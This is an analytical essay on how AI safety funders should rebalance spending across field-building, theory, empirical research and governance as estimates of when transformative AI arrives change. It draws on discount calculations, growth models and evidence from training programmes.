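# How sensitive AI safety funding should be to changes in timeline estimates

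## What do AI safety funders choose, and how do timelines enter the choice?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Foundations, governments and some AI companies fund it. Much of the work can help only if it produces results before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI able to change the world drastically, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress, or by seizing control if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive. Credible estimates, which people in the field call timelines, range from a year or two to several decades.

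Funders have to plan around timeline estimates, which change. A foundation that expected transformative AI around 2040 and now expects it around 2032 might reasonably redo its whole budget, or it might review each grant and find that it would make nearly all of them again. The right response depends on the foundation's options and how the arrival date changes the value of each.

### Pace and mix

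A funder's pace is the share of its capital that it spends each year. Its mix is how it divides that spending among kinds of work.

Timelines affect how fast funders should spend. Money held back can earn a return and go to better projects later, but it loses most of its usefulness for safety if transformative AI arrives before it is spent. Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, used a mathematical model to test the intuition that short timelines call for fast spending, and found that they do under plausible assumptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* treats the choice as an optimisation problem whose solution is a schedule of spending over the years. In practice, Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, has also moved towards faster spending. Its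 *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) starts from the premise that transformative AI may arrive soon. The funder reports larger grants and faster decisions, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building.

Timelines affect the choice of mix because kinds of work differ in their payoff delay, the time between a grant and when its results can affect the outcome. A funder can change the mix without changing the pace, for instance by moving money from student programmes to experiments, or raise the pace without changing the mix by doubling every grant. In practice, though, each decision limits the other. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that when little time remains, it is hard to usefully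 spend tens of billions of dollars, because new researchers need training and new projects need time to grow. A funder that neglected training in earlier years may then have money it cannot spend well.

### Four kinds of work

EA Funds, which makes grants to early-stage projects, has a new Transformative AI Fund that focuses primarily on technical AI safety and AI governance, with field-building and forecasting as supporting areas. Technical safety includes both theory and experiment, which are rather different activities, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of work.

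Field-building adds people, organisations and skills to AI safety. Kairos, which began in 2024 by supporting university groups, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend two years bringing talented people into the field and starting new organisations. Such work helps only after the people involved have learned the subject, found a post and produced something. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* shows how long the benefits can take to appear. In 2019 the funder made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project by students with ties to a Stanford initiative. The project grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a research training programme that Coefficient Giving now counts among its most important grantees.

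Theory is mathematical and conceptual research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) that does not depend on experiments with current models. The Alignment Project, a grant programme of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is paying the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues to apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the team models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. It also studies what designers could gain by making a system remember some things and forget others, an option human institutions lack.

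Empirical research consists of safety experiments on existing AI models. Coefficient Giving supports the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Most experiments receive far less. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on models whose weights anyone can download. The company would like to see, for example, an attempt to train a model to get better at defending computer systems but hardly any better at attacking them.

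Governance covers work on laws, company policies, standards and international agreements about AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. The call for proposals in the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) sets aside a larger sum, about $10 million, for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do.

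Real grants often fit more than one of these categories. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces money for both research and field-building at a single nonprofit. The $160 million that Coefficient Giving committed in July 2026 to Resolution, a new nonprofit, pays for both theory and experiments. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the funder's biggest technical safety grant yet. Resolution also illustrates why funders should not assume that a kind of work takes a fixed time to produce results. Its staff think superintelligence could come within a few years, which would ordinarily be a reason to avoid theory. They are pursuing theory anyway because, as Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains, they believe AI systems can now speed it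 up by doing a non-trivial part of the work.

### Timelines as distributions

A forecast of transformative AI is best stated as a probability distribution over dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published one for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord divided it by US presidential term:

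| Period of arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term (2029–2033) | 35% |
| The term after that (2033–2037) | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he put more than a tenth of the probability after 2050. A foundation that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the distribution. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since moved its forecasts much earlier.

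Comparing only medians can also exaggerate how much forecasters disagree. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly, but their distributions had the same general shape and overlapped considerably.

The date also depends on the milestone. Forethought organises its analysis around the full automation of AI research and development. Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned and will also be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median is 2038, and some of the eight years between that date and Kokotajlo's may come from the choice of milestone. Ord's two conditions could also be met at different times, since AI might double the rate of progress some years before it could take over the world, or conceivably after.

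A funder needs to know the date by which safety work must have had its effect. Forecasts are less ambiguous when they use milestones that outsiders can check, such as the one about remote jobs, but the funder must then also estimate how long before or after the milestone the deadline falls. When a published median drops by three years, the funder first needs to establish whether the deadline has moved with it.

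### From probabilities to an allocation

An allocation is a complete plan: so much money each year, divided in such a way. Its expected value is the sum, over all arrival dates, of the probability of each date times what the allocation would achieve if that date were the true one. In symbols, for an allocation *a* and arrival dates *t*,

V(a) = Σ p(t) × v(a, t)

where p(t) is the probability of date *t* and v(a, t) is the good that *a* does if transformative AI arrives then. With Kokotajlo's figures the sum has four terms: 0.28 times the result if arrival falls in the current presidential term, plus 0.35 times the result if it falls in the next, and so on. The best allocation is the one with the highest total. Forethought works with the same two ingredients and uses the word leverage for how much good a strategy can be expected to do if a given timeline is the true one; whether leverage is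 greater when time is short is a dispute in its own right.

A new forecast changes p(t) but does not by itself change v(a, t), which depends on how research, training and politics work. We can then define sensitivity as how much the best allocation changes when the probabilities change. Bad news about timelines can lower the expected value of every allocation without changing which one is best.

Suppose that transformative AI will arrive in either 2028 or 2040, and a foundation is choosing between a plan weighted towards research and one weighted towards training. The numbers are invented and measure good done in arbitrary units.

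| Plan | If arrival is in 2028 | If arrival is in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Research-heavy | 6 | 10 |
| Training-heavy | 2 | 8 |

The research-heavy plan is better on both dates, so it has the higher expected value whatever the probability of each date. If the probability of 2028 rises from 10% to 90%, the expected value of the research-heavy plan falls from 9.6 to 6.4, and that of the training-heavy plan falls from 7.4 to 2.6. The foundation should still choose the research-heavy plan, so the sensitivity of its choice to the timeline estimate is zero.

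Suppose the training-heavy plan achieves 14 instead of 8 if arrival is in 2040, because a dozen years is long enough for its graduates to train others. Each plan is then best for one arrival date, and the two score equally when the probability of 2028 is 50%. An update from 10% to 40% still doesn't change the decision, but an update from 45% to 55%, a third of the size, reverses it. Switching gains little at 55%, where the research-heavy plan scores 7.8 and the training-heavy plan 7.4, so a foundation that failed to switch would lose about 5% of the achievable value. At 90% the scores are 6.4 and 3.2, and it would lose half.

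Funders seldom face an all-or-nothing choice of this sort. They divide money among kinds of work that have diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar on one kind achieves less than the one before, and under diminishing returns the best division shifts gradually. A simple case shows by how much. Let a share *x* of the budget go to fast work, which helps only if arrival is early, and the rest to slow work, which helps only if arrival is late. Let the good done grow with the logarithm of the money, a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the funder maximises

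p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

At the best split, another dollar does equal expected good whether it goes to fast work or to other work. If p is the chance of early arrival and x is the share of the budget spent on fast work, this means p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), which gives x = p. If the chance of early arrival rises from 28% to 50%, the share of fast work should also rise from 28% to 50%.

That result assumes that each kind of work is worthless on the other date. Suppose that fast and slow work matter equally on the late date, because experiments done now still inform what researchers do in the 2030s. The best share of fast work is then (1 + p)/2, and the same update moves it from 64% to 75%, half as far as before. The more value a kind of work keeps if the forecast is wrong, the less its budget should depend on the forecast.

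### Two positions

Some people who advise funders think a large change in timelines calls for a large reallocation. Forethought lists strategies whose value depends on timelines. Outreach to high-school and college students looks much less valuable if full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. Backing politicians in junior offices also looks less valuable on short timelines, since they need years to reach influential ones. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if time is short. On this view, a funder that moved most of its probability from the 2040s to the next two years but kept the same grants would be paying for work that will probably finish too late.

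The opposing view is that most good work is worth funding on any credible timeline, so even big updates should change funding only at the margin. Forethought also supports this view in a rough note, though it has limited confidence in the note's methods. Many strategies help whether advanced AI arrives early or late. For example, research aimed at an early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if there is more time. Some work aimed at a late arrival also has to start early to be finished at all.

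These positions are closer than they sound. In the logarithmic example, fast and slow work both deserve some money at every probability short of certainty, as the second position holds, but their shares still change one for one with the forecast, as the first position holds. Calling work "worth funding on any timeline" means that it should get some money, but funders also have to decide how much. The actual disagreement is about how long each kind of work takes to pay off, how quickly its returns diminish, and how much of its value remains if the date is wrong.

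## Is slow work such as field-building still worth funding when timelines shorten?

Field-building is the standard example of slow work. Whether funders should move money from slow work to faster work when timelines shorten depends mostly on how long the slow work takes to produce results and how much it would achieve if it had time to finish. Funders also have other reasons to value future results less, and some of those have little to do with AI timelines.

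### Four discounts

The arrival discount reduces a project's value to account for the chance that transformative AI comes before the project produces results. If a training programme will produce its first researchers in 2030, and there is a 40% chance that transformative AI comes before then, the programme keeps 60% of the value it would otherwise have. A new timeline estimate changes this discount directly.

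Another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could also stop a project before it produces results. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery, at about one in six over the next century. Unaligned AI accounted for about 10 percentage points of that, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes, and a funder who included it here would count AI twice. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or less than 0.1% a year, though the right figure is somewhat higher because smaller disasters could also disrupt a project. Two researchers at Forethought guessed at the risk of catastrophes other than AI takeover, including those that merely set civilisation back. Their guesses were 1.5% and 3% if full automation of AI research comes by 2027, and 4.5% and 5% if it comes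 by 2045. By these guesses, waiting eighteen more years adds two or three percentage points of risk, so a project that takes four years longer than its rival loses less than 1% of its value, which is too little to decide many grants.

Research results can also lose their value before transformative AI arrives. Researchers may discover that they worked on the wrong problem, or better tools may make years of effort easy to repeat. Partly for these reasons, Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Obsolescence is therefore a reason to delay research, while the arrival discount favours finishing it sooner. Shorter timelines leave less time for findings to become obsolete, although fast AI progress may make them obsolete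 more quickly.

The work's value should also be discounted because other people might have done it anyway. Forethought expects governments and philanthropists to do more about AI takeover if they have longer to notice the danger, so this discount is probably larger on long timelines. That is one reason some people give short timelines extra weight. A shorter timeline therefore raises the arrival discount but probably lowers this one.

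Funders can blame shorter AI timelines for losses that have another cause if they don't separate the discount for timelines from the discount for people who would have joined the field anyway. Suppose a programme will add ten researchers to the field after four years, and half of them would have joined without it. If the chance of arrival within four years rises from 21% to 50%, the programme's expected contribution falls by 37%, from 4.0 researchers to 2.5. Now suppose the funder had overlooked the researchers who would have joined anyway, and only accounts for them when the new timelines prompt a review. The estimate then falls by more than two thirds, from 7.9 researchers to 2.5. Nearly three quarters of that drop comes from correcting the earlier omission, though the funder may attribute all of it to AI.

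### How much better must slow work be?

The arrival discount is easiest to calculate if the chance of arrival is the same every year. Let *m* be the median number of years until transformative AI arrives. The chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is 2^(−t/m), which is one half after *m* years and one quarter after 2*m* years. A project that pays off *k* years later than its rival is less likely to be in time by a factor of 2^(k/m), so to be an equally good bet it must do 2^(k/m) times as much good if both finish in time. The yearly chance of arrival enters the discount rate of a spending model in the same way.

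| Extra delay | Median 20 years | Median 12 years | Median 8 years | Median 4 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 2 years | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 years | 1.32 | 1.59 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |

A project that takes four years longer than its rival to produce results must be 1.26 times as good to be worth choosing when the median timeline is twelve years, and twice as good when the median is four. If the slow project is three times as good, a funder should still prefer it at a four-year median. The faster project would win only if the median fell below about two and a half years. When the extra delay is one year, the timeline hardly matters, because the threshold is 1.06 at a twelve-year median and 1.19 at a four-year median, and few funders can compare grants that precisely.

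Most forecasters do not think the yearly chance of arrival is constant. The figures by presidential term that Ord took from Kokotajlo's forecast of March 2026 imply a 72% chance of no arrival by January 2029, 37% by January 2033 and 24% by January 2037. On those figures, a project that pays off in January 2033 must be 1.9 times as good as one that pays off in January 2029 to be equally worth funding. Moving the payoff from 2033 to 2037 requires a factor of only 1.5. If a forecast has a peak in the next few years and a long tail, delay reduces a project's expected value most when it moves completion from before the peak to just after it. A few more years of delay matter less for a project that cannot finish before the peak anyway.

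In 2026 Ord applied the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, place with a publisher, write, and get to readers. Ord, who had once thought there was no longer time for another book, put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without the deadline. To be equally valuable, it needs to be only 1.25 times as good as something that has an immediate effect. Someone with Kokotajlo's March forecast, whose median was 2030, would have to discount the book's value by about half.

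Ord guessed that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. This is because the best option is often several times better than the second best, which is enough to clear most of the hurdles in the table. For a funder choosing among hundreds of applications, however, the weakest application it funds and the strongest one it rejects will be nearly equal in value. Timelines should therefore change decisions near the cutoff more often than decisions about the strongest projects.

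The table also treats each payoff as a single event, which makes training look better than it is. A new researcher contributes every year until transformative AI arrives, so a shorter timeline cuts years from the end of that career as well as making it less likely to start. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, and ignoring retirement and career changes, a one-year course can be expected to produce about sixteen years of useful work if the median is twelve years, and just under five if the median is four. That change in the median reduces the value of the course by 70%, but reduces the value of a grant that pays an existing researcher for the coming year by only about 6%. Five years of research is still a lot to get from one year of training, but only if someone will pay the researcher's salary.

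### When does growth beat direct work?

The strongest argument for field-building is that it compounds. New members of a field recruit and teach others, so a dollar spent on recruitment now may make possible several dollars' worth of work later. Suppose that this work grows by a share *g* each year. After *t* years each dollar has become (1 + g)^t dollars' worth of work, and the chance that there is still time to use it is 2^(−t/m). Their product increases with time only if

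m > ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

The right-hand side is the field's doubling time. Spending on field growth does more good than spending on direct work now if the field doubles before the chance that the work arrives in time has halved.

The effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing the most good, supplied much of AI safety's early staff and money. Forethought estimates that the community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Funding growth is worth more than funding direct work if the median timeline exceeds 7.3 years at 10% growth, or 3.1 years at 25%. Ord's median, twelve years away, exceeds both thresholds. Kokotajlo's median in March 2026 was about four years away, so the better choice depends on the growth rate. A million dollars put into growth for four years would have an expected value equal to $1.2 million of direct work at 25%, but $730,000 at 10%.

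AI safety has grown faster than effective altruism as a whole. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that the staff of organisations doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew by about 30% a year. These organisations together employ about 500 people. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports faster growth across the whole field, with the number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI rising 3,000%, from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. That works out at 54% a year, or a doubling every 1.6 years.

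The formula should use the growth that an extra dollar causes, not the full 54%, because 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's expansion to the public interest that followed large language models. For individual programmes, the extra growth is hard to measure but easy to bound. BlueDot Impact, which has run courses on AI safety since 2021, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of those people only 10% more likely to join, BlueDot's team of seven has added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Nobody has measured the 10%, but at 2% the team would still have added about twenty careers, or almost three per staff member.

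Diminishing returns raise the required median. If the good done by a field grows with the square root of its size, the field must quadruple to do twice as much good, and the required median doubles, to 14.5 years at 10% growth and 6.2 years at 25%. Returns also diminish faster for some kinds of staff than for others. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation (a Berkeley research centre that runs training programmes) estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in other roles. The next research fellow probably adds less than the next person who can manage an organisation.

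Growth can also stall. Ord expected a movement to grow exponentially only until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. After that, more recruitment money brings in few people, and past recruitment is better seen as a lasting improvement in the movement's capacity. A movement can also lose members or drift from its purpose, and Forethought suggests allowing for this in the growth rate. With a 5% yearly chance that a movement collapses, the threshold rises from 3.1 years to 4.0 at 25% growth and from 7.3 years to 15.7 at 10% growth. Historical growth rates understate this risk because they come from movements that survived.

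However, many trainees do useful research during their training, while the formula assumes that money spent on growth achieves nothing until later. If a fellowship produces half as much good research during training as a direct grant of the same size, its graduates' later work has to make up only the other half. With a four-year delay and a four-year median, that later work would need to be as valuable as the whole direct grant, rather than twice as valuable.

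### Which work belongs early?

Ord gave a broader account of when work on existential risk does the most good. The main reason to wait is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to prevent it. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making a particular kind of AI safer may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere. For this reason, other things being equal, an hour of work does more good if it is done later.

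Some kinds of work are more valuable the earlier they happen. One is work that changes a field's direction, which Ord calls course setting, because the field then spends less time going the wrong way. Another is lasting improvement in a person's or an organisation's abilities. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end, and an organisation gains more from good management if it has it for longer. Growth is also more valuable early because it compounds. Ord estimates that an hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

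The last consideration is serial depth. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and extra staff cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this. The examples in the business literature seemed to involve a couple of years at most, and it was unclear how much earlier than that anyone needed to begin.

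Ord concluded that the next decade should lean towards course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that research on specific risks should mostly come later. He thought early research might be worth less than a tenth of later research, while early movement building might be worth ten times as much as later work. But Ord was planning for a period of 25 to 35 years. In 2014, the median expert in a survey of 174 expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050.

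If the median estimate is four or twelve years, the balance shifts towards research. Nearsightedness matters less because researchers can now experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. Growth has fewer years to compound. Serial depth becomes more urgent because a research programme with two or three necessary stages may have to start immediately or not at all. Course setting is still valuable, but a field that changes direction has less time to benefit. Ord favoured flexible resources because they can serve whatever need turns out to matter, but they lose some of that advantage once the needs are clearer.

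In 2014, readers doubted that a field should put off its research. One replied that a movement needs something to build itself around, and that people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk about it. People also learn things by doing research that they can't learn by planning, and a movement that postpones its main work may break up before starting it. Ord had already accepted part of this argument, saying that some early research would be worth doing because it attracts academics and donors, or shows whether a risk is real.

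The Effective Altruism Forum featured the paper again in January 2026 and asked readers whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. One commenter thought so, because the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. This gives some support to Ord's advice, but the people who answer such a question are mostly people the movement succeeded in recruiting.

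### How long field-building takes

The calculations above depend heavily on *k*, the extra delay. For people who already have technical skills, the delay is usually months. In 2024 MATS kept 36 scholars for an extension of its research programme. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of leaving, and that 75% had published their results in some form. These scholars had done well enough in the main programme to stay on, so an average trainee would take longer.

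New researchers can also take time to contribute after they find a job. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 77% of respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 7.1 had published something since the programme, compared with 36% of those from the two most recent cohorts. The recent alumni may simply not have had time to publish. The comparison covers only 106 people, and successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence of a lag between training and published work than of how many alumni succeed.

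Some programmes combine training with research from the first week. The AI company Anthropic pays fellows to spend four months on a safety project under one of its researchers, at a cost of roughly $125,000 each in stipend and computing. Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. Anthropic first said that over 40% had received full-time job offers, and later advertised a range of 25–50%. Programmes like this take about as long to produce results as an ordinary research grant, so it would be a mistake to treat them as slow work.

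Short courses are harder to judge, because some participants already have jobs waiting. ARENA, a course of about five weeks in technical AI safety skills, has published figures for several cohorts. *ARENA 5.0 Impact Report* counts eight participants with confirmed offers of full-time safety work by the end of the course, most of whom had their offers before it began. The cohort of September 2025 ended with four people holding offers and 23 applying or planning to apply, according to *ARENA 6.0 Impact Report*. *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* lists six participants in 2026 with full-time positions starting within four months, all of them offered before the course. ARENA may have made the participants who already had offers better at their jobs, but it did not get them those jobs. A funder who counted them as new researchers because they started work soon after the course would overstate its effect.

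The evidence on whether people stay in the field, as opposed to how fast they enter it, is encouraging. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the research fellowship's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

Experienced professionals may need even less training. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running leading AI safety organisations described whom they hire. Several said that, outside technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience could be ready for a post after a course or fellowship. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) tests whether consulting firms could supply machine-learning engineers ready to work on safety. Hiring a consultant skips most of the pipeline, but it doesn't produce someone who will choose good research problems without supervision.

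For many of these people, the slow part is getting hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Another organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least twenty candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately, yet posts stayed empty for months. The interviews cover too few people to show how common this is. Where it happens, a funder could get results sooner by paying for recruiters and managers, but would gain little by paying to attract more applicants.

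### Should funders cut early-stage outreach?

Outreach to students who have never considered AI safety has the longest and least certain delay before it produces results. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was given a book on superintelligence in the first week of university in 2015. Hobbhahn took degrees in cognitive science and machine learning, began safety research in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. If the delay is eight years, outreach must be about 1.6 times as good as immediate work when the median timeline is twelve years, and four times as good when the median is four.

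These doubts predate current timelines. In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022), Thomas Woodside wrote that if human-level AI was five years away, movement building among undergraduates would not matter at all. By early 2025 some organisers had adopted a milder version of this view. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* describes field-building as "on a deadline". The deadline is the point when AI can do nearly all remote work and human safety researchers become largely obsolete. The paper advises groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two or three years.

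AI may also overtake newcomers before they learn enough to be useful. Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, argued for more of this work in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). A commenter who expected very capable AI in 2028 replied that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never match frontier systems at research. The commenter concluded that funders should already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. The 50% figure is a guess, but if it is right, it reduces the value of outreach by more than the arrival discount alone, because the new researcher's useful career would end before transformative AI arrives.

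Other commenters answered that much AI safety work is not research. Explaining the risks to officials and the public, or helping governments coordinate, may remain human work for longer. The first commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. Newcomers can also use AI models to learn faster. This reply is persuasive for policy, but it supports a different kind of outreach from the kind that recruits computer-science students into research fellowships.

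Selective programmes have many more applicants than places. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and about 120 received offers. More outreach would probably make the best 120 applicants slightly stronger, but most of the people it reached would not get a place. Funding more places or more mentors would put people to work sooner. Training also carries some risk of harm, because trainees can take jobs that make AI more capable and so bring transformative AI closer. A commenter from MATS said that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one.

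The main argument for keeping early outreach is that it often leads to useful work sooner than it seems. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one defender had often seen people, including some university students, begin useful work within a year of getting involved, and thought that short timelines counted mainly against outreach in high schools. Max Nadeau, one of Bergal's own examples, had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning bootcamp before helping to teach it, and the teaching led to an internship at Redwood Research. Another, Gabriel Wu, joined a weekly discussion group as a first-year student at Harvard and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal chose people who had done well and who had become involved within about the last five years, so these cases show that a quick start is possible but not how common it is. They still count against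 Woodside's claim that five years is too short for undergraduates to matter.

Outreach also seems to change what people do. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people for the main influences on their careers, and 60% named a programme or organisation that its field-building team was funding. A quarter named university groups, more than any other influence. Bergal warns that some respondents came through those same programmes, and that the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when far fewer people had heard of AI risk. Today's students may find the subject without a university group, in which case each group would contribute less.

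Two further considerations favour outreach regardless of its average speed. First, another commenter expected donors who have grown rich from Anthropic shares to give heavily to AI safety. If they do, good people and projects will become scarcer than funds, which strengthens the case for field-building, especially if it starts before the money arrives. Second, someone replying to *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* pointed out that people with little experience in AI safety have produced some of its best work, and that over two years undergraduates will often look more promising than graduate students. A funder who limits outreach by age or degree may therefore lose some of the fastest entrants.

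The evidence supports moving money within field-building more strongly than moving it out. When the median timeline falls from twelve years to four, the hurdle rises from 1.06 to 1.19 for a programme whose trainees contribute within a year, and there is almost no hurdle for one whose trainees do research from the start. Broad outreach to people who are five or more years from a useful job loses far more. This outreach should be cut first, especially where it leads to research fellowships that already reject most applicants. There is a stronger case for funding outreach to people with scarcer skills, such as managers and policy specialists.

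A funder can shrink a programme without closing it. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* recommends keeping student groups alive even if timelines are probably short, because capable students arrive every year, the forecasts could be wrong, and it is much easier to find a new leader for an existing group than to revive a dead one. It suggests writing handover documents and choosing successors early, which cost little. The funder loses a small grant if transformative AI comes in 2028, but if it comes in 2040, the group can grow again without starting from nothing.

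## How should the mix of theory, empirical research and governance change?

Shorter timelines make slow work less likely to finish in time. They also make it more likely that transformative AI will resemble today's systems and come from today's companies, which favours work tied to either. Both effects favour experiments on current models over theory, which is slower and less tied to today's systems. Governance includes some of the fastest and some of the slowest work in AI safety, so the effect of shorter timelines depends on the project.

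### Theory

Theory usually takes the longest to become useful. Someone has to find a result, others have to turn it into a technique, and an AI company then has to adopt it. In 2013, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began to focus mainly on agent foundations, the mathematics of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. In 2017 it turned to more engineering-heavy research, and in 2020 it reported that this push had largely failed. In 2023, MIRI still thought that researchers understood far less than they would need to align AI smarter than humans.

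Some people think new theory would now come too late to help. In a comment on John Wentworth's *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), Jacob Cannell observed that early contributions to a technology tend to be abstract and later ones practical. The basic principles of aerodynamics were already decades old when the Wright brothers began experimenting with aircraft. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it probably exists already. Cannell advised against starting a research career that would take five years to produce anything. If AGI is less than five years away, the best plan might be to become a research engineer quickly.

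The comparison with the Wright brothers suits AI capabilities better than AI safety. The Wright brothers had a theory of flight to build on. If alignment still lacks an equivalent theory, engineers can't make up for that by working faster, and a funder who stops paying for theory is betting that engineers won't need it.

Another reply is based on serial depth, Ord's term for work whose stages must be done in order. Suppose a programme of such work takes eight years, and the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant. If the programme starts now, it has a 63% chance of finishing in time when the median timeline is twelve years, and 25% when the median is four. If it starts two years later, the chances are 56% and 18%. The shorter timeline makes the programme much less valuable, but it also increases the share of that value lost by waiting two years, from 11% to 29%.

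People may also not have to finish long-horizon research themselves. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that AI systems may at some point take over alignment research and could then continue whatever directions people have described by then. Nesov considers even a hopelessly incomplete agenda useful if researchers can later give it to a capable AI system as a prompt. David Manheim agreed, and added that superintelligence could be far off even if an early form of AGI comes soon.

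One objection in the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* is that AI will speed up capabilities research too. Finishing a theory sooner doesn't help if companies build dangerous AI first. Someone would also have to persuade the companies' leaders to use their AI systems to work on the theory.

By Nesov's argument, theory becomes useful once researchers have stated a problem well enough for an AI system to work on it. That could take a year or two for a problem that would take people ten years to solve. The argument favours grants for formulating problems and sketching approaches over grants for working out the details. Resolution's programme is a large bet on a similar idea.

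### Are timelines irrelevant to alignment research?

Wentworth's post argues more generally that whether AGI is ten, thirty or a hundred years away rarely changes what anyone should do, though it may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival. Wentworth estimated that, at any given time, it would take about 18 months, and probably less than six, to implement, test and deploy the best existing alignment idea. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should do whatever most improves their understanding, which could be theory or experiment. For recruitment and training, the threshold is about five years.

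A commenter called sudo replied that some projects, such as defining what an agent is, are worth starting only if there is time to finish them. Similarly, a company that needs to show off a self-driving car soon will use special road markings and write separate rules for awkward cases, while a company trying to solve the general problem will train better end-to-end models. Wentworth disagreed and called this a crux. Wentworth thinks the foundational problems that matter block many approaches at once, so progress on any of them should also help with nearer-term work. For example, Wentworth's research on abstraction grew out of agent foundations but may be useful for tools that interpret AI models. Funders can ask applicants what their work would be good for if it stopped halfway, without having to settle the general disagreement.

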